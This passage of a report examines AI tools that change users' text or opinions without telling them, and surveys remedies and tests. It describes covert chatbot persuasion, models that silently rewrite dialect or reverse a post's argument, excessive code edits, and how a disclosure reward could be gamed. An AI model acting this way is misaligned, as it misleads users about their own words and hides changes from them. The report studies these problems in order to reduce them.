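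One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Its remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words in the sentences that named the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity isn't the full explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the covert argument because of their assignment.

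The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while most covert remarks were days or weeks old when their effect was measured. For people who had an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument rose to 0.14, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. That group wasn't random, so the figure is only suggestive. The covert version also wasn't perfectly hidden, since its users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

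These results are evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change millions of people's opinions by having a chatbot slip in occasional remarks. They are less reassuring about tools that people use to write about a subject. The biased autocomplete suggestions described earlier moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with 0.05 points for the covert chatbot, though the autocomplete experiment also measured opinions soon after the task. Velez and colleagues warn that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

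The experiment measured only what participants believed, so it doesn't cover changes to their words. A chatbot can persuade someone only if the subject comes up and she finds its argument convincing. An editing tool can change her argument whenever she pastes in a text, even if she disagrees with the new version, as long as she doesn't notice the change. When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked models to improve posts, some came back arguing the opposite side. If the writers had published those versions, readers would have seen a different opinion, even if the writers' own views had not changed.

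## Which interface and training remedies work

Remedies for silent changes can reduce how much the tool alters what the user wanted left alone, or let the user see and undo its remaining changes, but few do both. A keyboard that replaces fewer words may still hide its replacements, and showing a clear list of edits doesn't make the model edit less.

### Suggesting instead of replacing

The simplest remedy for silent autocorrection is to offer the correction and wait for the user to accept it, but this can slow people down. In *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze, 2020), 170 people copied short phrases on their own Android phones, using the researchers' own prediction bar and autocorrection. Choosing a word from the bar took about two seconds longer than typing it. Fixing a wrong autocorrection took 5.5 seconds on average,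 and autocorrection had no significant effect on overall typing speed. In *How do people type on mobile devices?*, a study of 37,000 volunteers, people who used autocorrect tended to type faster, and people who used word prediction tended to type more slowly. This is a correlation, and fast typists may just prefer autocorrect.

Replacement seems faster than suggestion when only the mistakes people catch are counted. If one replacement in eleven is wrong, as in the "finna" example, fixing the mistakes takes an average of half a second per replacement, compared with two seconds for picking a suggestion. The participants had the correct phrase in front of them, but someone writing to a friend doesn't and may miss more mistakes.

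A keyboard can also keep automatic replacement but require more confidence before it overrides a valid word. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (2017) describes a Google keyboard that penalizes corrections to words that are already valid. In the noisy-channel method, this is like dividing the alternative's score by a number. With less AAE in the training text, "finally" outscored "finna" by about 10.5 to 1, so dividing by 20 would be enough to keep "finna". But the penalty applies only if the developer's list of valid words includes "finna".

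### Marked edits that the writer accepts one by one

For longer texts, an editor can strike out the old words, show the new ones in color and let the writer accept or dismiss each change. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) tested such an editor, InkSync. In the first of two studies, 52 people customized sales emails. They rated their sense of control at 4.3 out of 5 when a chatbot's edits appeared as marked changes, the same as when they edited by hand. The rating was 3.9 when the chatbot only replied in a side panel.

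People can feel in control and still miss errors. In the second study, 35 people edited emails about places they were unlikely to know well, and the researchers had the chatbot put false facts in about half of its suggested edits. When InkSync only marked each edit, participants kept out 23.4% of the false ones. This rose to 43.5% when InkSync also warned that an edit contained new, unverified information and offered searches to check it. Adding a separate review of the finished email brought the share of errors prevented or detected to 73%. Participants did the task without warnings first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

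The warning would not have helped the novelist, because "She has finished it" adds no new fact to look up. But she knows her character's speech far better than most participants knew Madagascar, so she might catch more bad edits than they did.

Reviewing edits is also tedious. Each fact check in the InkSync study took 44 seconds on average. In *TreeWriter* (2026), writers valued highlighted changes, but many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely, even though the software asked them to confirm each one. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that being able to reject suggestions made people confident that the writing was still theirs. This ability may also have hidden the AI's influence, since people couldn't choose which ideas the AI showed them.

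Grouping similar edits might make a long list easier to review. In *What's the Difference?* (2025), 50 people compared two sets of ten short AI-written texts that differed in one systematic way. Without help, fewer than 60% noticed a difference in gender and only 25% noticed a difference in which crops the texts mentioned. More people found the differences when the researchers showed them the word pattern behind each one. An editing tool could similarly report that it had changed "been" to "has" in 14 places and offer one button to reverse all 14. But participants in that study weren't reviewing edits to their own writing.

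*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) instead proposes designs that require writers to act on every suggestion, so they can't accept a whole rewrite with one click. These designs have been evaluated only informally so far. They might suit a personal essay, but few people would want to fix 40 typos that way.

### Notices with a way back

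Search engines have long used a compromise between replacing a query and asking the user about it. Someone who misspells a name gets results for the corrected spelling, with a line that reads "showing results for" the new query and a link to search for the original. Users need an extra click only when the guess is wrong.

This pattern would suit AI tools that make one definite choice. A translation app could show that it used the formal "vous" and offer a button for "tu", which would help even a user who reads no French. The pattern works less well for a rewritten page, where a single link could only undo all the changes at once. There seem to be no user studies of the pattern in AI tools.

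Apps built on OpenAI's image tool can show users the rewritten prompt, which lets them see the change but not necessarily undo it. The effect of showing the prompt on users remains untested. Few people would want to read 80 words about the Seattle skyline to find the one detail that spoiled their picture. Highlighting the added words would make that detail easier to find.

A notice that the model has switched, like the one in Anthropic's apps, is easier to act on than a general warning. General warnings failed to protect people from biased autocomplete, but someone who learns that a different model answered only has to decide whether to switch back. This notice also hasn't been tested in a user study, and people may start ignoring it if harmless requests often trigger it.

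### Settings for dialect and formality

A setting lets users state a preference once, but only if the menu includes it. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019), which describes Google's Gboard keyboard, gives the example of Frisian and Limburgish, with about 1.5 million speakers combined in the Netherlands. These speakers can type nearly every character they need on a Dutch keyboard, but the keyboard then autocorrects in Dutch. Many Arabic speakers told the researchers that their keyboards mishandled most of their chat messages, which they wrote in local varieties.

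Software often identifies languages by standard codes, and Platzgummer and colleagues explain that a variety without one is effectively invisible to language technology. Bavarian has a code, but country codes, which distinguish Canadian French from other French, don't cover regions within a country. A menu built only from such codes would therefore do a poor job of distinguishing the German dialects of South Tyrol from neighboring dialects.

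The model also has to obey the setting, and Llama 3.3 70B did so only partly when asked for European Portuguese. A setting that works most of the time is risky because the user may stop checking the output. A single setting may not be enough for someone who wants standard English in emails to her boss and AAE in messages to her sister.

### An exact-wording mode

Telling a model to keep certain words reduces changes but doesn't prevent them. Prompts to preserve the writer's voice left much of the stylistic shift in place, and models still replaced a named coding service in 10% of answers. An exact-wording mode would be stricter because ordinary software would check the model's output against the passages the user had locked and reject any output that changed them.

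*RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for documents in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in science. Before any editing, two language models turn the user's instruction into a contract that states which files may change, how many lines may change and which exact fragments must remain. For a request to change a paper's title, the contract would allow two changed lines in one file and protect the author's name and the section labels. The editing model can then propose any edit, but the software saves only those that satisfy the contract.

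The researchers tested the system by planting forbidden changes in the edits or documents. None got through in 144 runs, 136 of which completed the requested edit. A larger test compared several methods, with up to 180 runs per method.

| Method | Runs that completed the edit safely | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edits, with no contract | 26% | 132 |
| Contract written by one model | 89% | 0 |
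| Contract written by one model and checked by another | 84% | 0 |

The larger test missed its preregistered standard because of one setup failure, so Chen and colleagues treat its results as descriptive. The researchers planted the faults, so the results show that the lock holds but not how often a model would try to break it. An overly strict contract can also block the edit the user wants.

Nobody has yet tested RevGuard with users, and they would have to know what to lock. The novelist could lock her dialogue and let the tool correct the narration, but the tool would then also leave typos in the dialogue. Switching off Excel's date conversion likewise helps only people who already know about the problem.

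### Rewarding the smallest sufficient edit

Training can address the unwanted changes themselves. If a reward depends only on the quality of the final text, a model isn't penalized for rewriting sentences that were already fine. Researchers can add a penalty for unnecessary edits.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured how much AI models change code beyond what a repair requires. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working Python programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered their average excess editing from 0.195 to 0.131 and slightly increased the share of bugs they fixed.

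To make the habit last without a special prompt, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with this reward:

reward = 0.1 − excess, if the repaired program passes its tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

The excess is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest repair, both measured relative to the length of the code. A working repair with an excess of 0.05 scores 0.05, while one with an excess of 0.35 scores −0.25, which is lower than the score for not fixing the bug.

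| Training method | Unfamiliar bugs fixed | Average excess in working repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for passing tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Reward for passing tests with small edits | 78.2% | 0.050 |
| Imitating minimal repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 |

Imitation produced tiny edits but generalized badly, and the model's score on a separate coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Training with the small-edit reward left that score about the same. It also reduced excess editing on real Java bugs from 0.114 to 0.060, although the small model fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training.

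Tian, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *CSRP*, used a similar idea for correcting Chinese text. Their reward depends partly on how efficiently an edit moves the text toward a reference correction:

efficiency = (distance from reference before − distance after) / size of the edit

For a partial correction, the reward is 2 + 5 × improvement × efficiency, where improvement is the share of the original distance that the edit removed. Suppose a sentence has four wrong characters. A model that fixes two and changes nothing else receives 4.5. A model that fixes three but spoils a correct one ends up equally close to the reference but receives only 3.25. For a sentence with no errors, the model receives 2 for leaving it alone and loses 2 for any change.

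The final training stage, which used this reward, raised precision from 48.7% to 57.2%, while recall barely changed (35.8% to 35.6%). Ordinary training on the same extra data reached a precision of 52.2%, so the reward seems to account for about five points of the gain.

Both methods, like the usual score for grammar checkers, depend on reference answers. Training for small edits can therefore reduce over-correction overall but still teach a model to edit out a dialect, unless people who know the dialect write the references.

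Developers may not need to retrain a model to get smaller edits. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro detailed instructions and examples, and had it correct 15 sentences at a time. It scored 78.3 on a standard test of learners' essays, using a measure that favors precision. The best single model with special training, from *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), scored 78.7. However, a basic instruction to make minimal edits caused the seven models tested to miss more errors, lowering recall by 6 to 22 percentage points.

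*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes another method, which generates several corrections of the same text and keeps only the edits that recur. This should remove one-off changes, but it is less promising for silent normalization. A model that consistently prefers "has finished" would make that edit in most versions, so the method would keep it.

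### Dialect data, raters and register labels

Training data from dialect communities gives a model more examples of their forms, while raters from those communities can change the reward for keeping them. In the earlier invented example, training with indifferent raters raised the chance of "She has finished it" from 60% to 84%. If the raters instead gave "She been finished it" an extra 0.2 points of reward, that chance would be about 41% after training.

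The evidence for adding dialect data or raters is indirect. Jais-2-70B, which specializes in Arabic, wrote Egyptian Arabic much more reliably than EuroLLM-9B, but the models also differ in size and many other ways. Researchers would need to train the same model with and without the added data or raters, then compare its edits. They would also need text written by speakers of the dialect, because reward models responded differently to machine-generated and human-written African American English.

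Speakers of a dialect may also disagree about when a tool should use it, so a few raters can't decide for everyone. Platzgummer and colleagues argue that communities should control their own language data, which could slow collection. They also point out that dialect speakers can pay more for the same message, even if models are trained on more examples. Many providers charge by the token, a piece of text that the model processes, and dialect words often break into more tokens than standard ones.

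For translation, developers can add a register label to each training example, such as "informal" for a French sentence with "tu". When a user selects "informal", the model is then most likely to choose "tu", even if "vous" is more common overall, because nearly all the training examples with that label contain "tu". Software can add these register labels, but people would probably have to label warmth or sarcasm.

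The closest recent results come from prompting. The Arabic and Portuguese tests described earlier show that users can influence which language variety a model uses by naming the one they want, but they don't show how much labeled training would add.

### Rewarding disclosure

A model is more likely to report its changes if the report earns a reward. Asking a grader whether the model seems open would be risky, because people in the study by Zheng and colleagues rated vague answers as more transparent than direct refusals. For edits, software can find the real changes by comparing the two texts, then check the model's note against them:

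disclosure score = unrequested changes that the note reports / all unrequested changes

A model could get a perfect score by rewriting everything and listing every change, so developers would also have to reward small edits and penalize false entries and notes too long to read.

Withheld content is harder to check, because there may be no original text to compare with the output. A grader could instead list what the user requested. For the roommate advertisement, the list would be the rent, the location, the smoking ban and the racial exclusion. The model would earn the reward only if each item appeared in the advertisement or in a note about what the model had left out.

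There is some evidence that training can make a model more candid. Qwen3-14B became more candid when researchers trained it against probes for dishonesty, but that experiment didn't cover edits.

### What a written rule achieves

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models not to make unrequested changes, though it lets a model in a chat alert the user if it thinks further changes are needed. But when another program will use the output and the developer has asked for only the edited text, the model should follow the instructions without comment. Many editing apps work this way, so a model can obey the rule and still give the user no note. The app would have to compare the texts and show the changes itself.

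In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe published OpenAI's results on how well six of its models follow the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The scores suggest that models can follow a long written document fairly well, but they don't isolate the document's effect, because newer models are also more capable and OpenAI trained the older ones before it wrote some of the rules. A fair test would compare two copies of one model, with only one trained on the rule.

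The overall score is also a poor measure of silent edits. The test has 596 prompts for 225 parts of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three per part. If three prompts tested unrequested changes to text, a model that failed all three would lose only half a percentage point. Guo and Wolfe call the test "low-resolution" and advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

### A test suite for silent changes

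A better test would give an editing tool the same content in several dialects and count what it changes. Each text would contain real typos and features the tool should leave alone, such as the stressed "been". The requests would range from "fix the typos" to "make this clearer but keep my voice".

*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes software that can produce many such texts. It rewrites standard American English into 18 regional dialects and 20 varieties of learner English, adding one documented feature at a time and using a second model to check that the meaning hasn't changed. The results can be artificial, as in "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank", so texts by real speakers should form the core of the test.

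Recent tests of office software show how to score the edits. *WordInferBench* (2026) gives one score for making the requested edit to a Word document and another for leaving everything else unchanged. *EditPPT* (2026) fails a slide if the tool makes an unauthorized change to it, even when the requested edit succeeds. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) also considers under-editing, such as correcting a figure in a spreadsheet but not in the slides that use it. If a test measured only unwanted changes, a tool could get a perfect score by doing nothing.

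The suite would report at least these numbers for each dialect:

| Measure | Calculation | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Requested fixes made | Typos fixed / all typos | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Unrequested changes | Protected features changed / all protected features | 30 of 200, or 15% |
| Share disclosed | Unrequested changes reported / all unrequested changes | 12 of 30, or 40% |
| Silent changes | Protected features changed without a report / all protected features | 18 of 200, or 9% |

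A note would count as disclosure only if it identified the change, so "improved clarity" would not count. The difference between how often tools silently change a dialect and how often they change the standard variety would show which speakers are more affected. Platzgummer and colleagues have called for companies to report a similar "dialect gap".

With 400 protected features per dialect, a measured rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, or more if errors cluster in a few texts. Testers should use the finished app as well as the underlying model, because the app may add hidden instructions. They should also have the app edit some texts repeatedly, since *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* found that errors build up. Speakers of each dialect would need to check a sample of the results, because AI reviewers often miss when rewording changes a passage's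 meaning.

### How strong the evidence is

In this table, "tested" means researchers measured the remedy's effect on unwanted changes or errors in a closely related task. "Indirect" means the evidence comes from a different task or a similar remedy, and "untested" means there is no evidence of either kind.

| Remedy | Does it reduce unwanted changes? | Can the user see and undo the rest? | Evidence |
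|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions instead of replacement | Yes, if users reject bad suggestions | Yes | Indirect: studies measured typing speed |
| Marked edits | Only if users reject them | Yes | Tested: for false facts, with 35 people |
| "Showing results for" | No | Yes, with one click | Untested |
| Displaying the rewritten prompt | No | See, but not always undo | Untested |
| Notice of a model switch | No | Yes, if users can switch back | Untested |
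| Dialect and formality settings | Yes, if the model obeys | No | Indirect: tests used prompts |
| Exact-wording mode | Yes, for locked text | Not outside the locked text | Tested: on LaTeX files, without users |
| Reward for small edits | Yes, if the references respect the dialect | No | Tested: on code and Chinese text |
| Dialect data and raters | Probably | No | Indirect: comparisons of different models |
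| Register labels in translation | Probably, for labeled features | No, but users can choose in advance | Indirect: tests used prompts |
| Reward for disclosure | Not by itself | See, and undo if the tool keeps the original | Indirect: from honesty training |
| Written rule for the model | Unclear | Only if the model or app reports changes | Indirect: from overall compliance scores |
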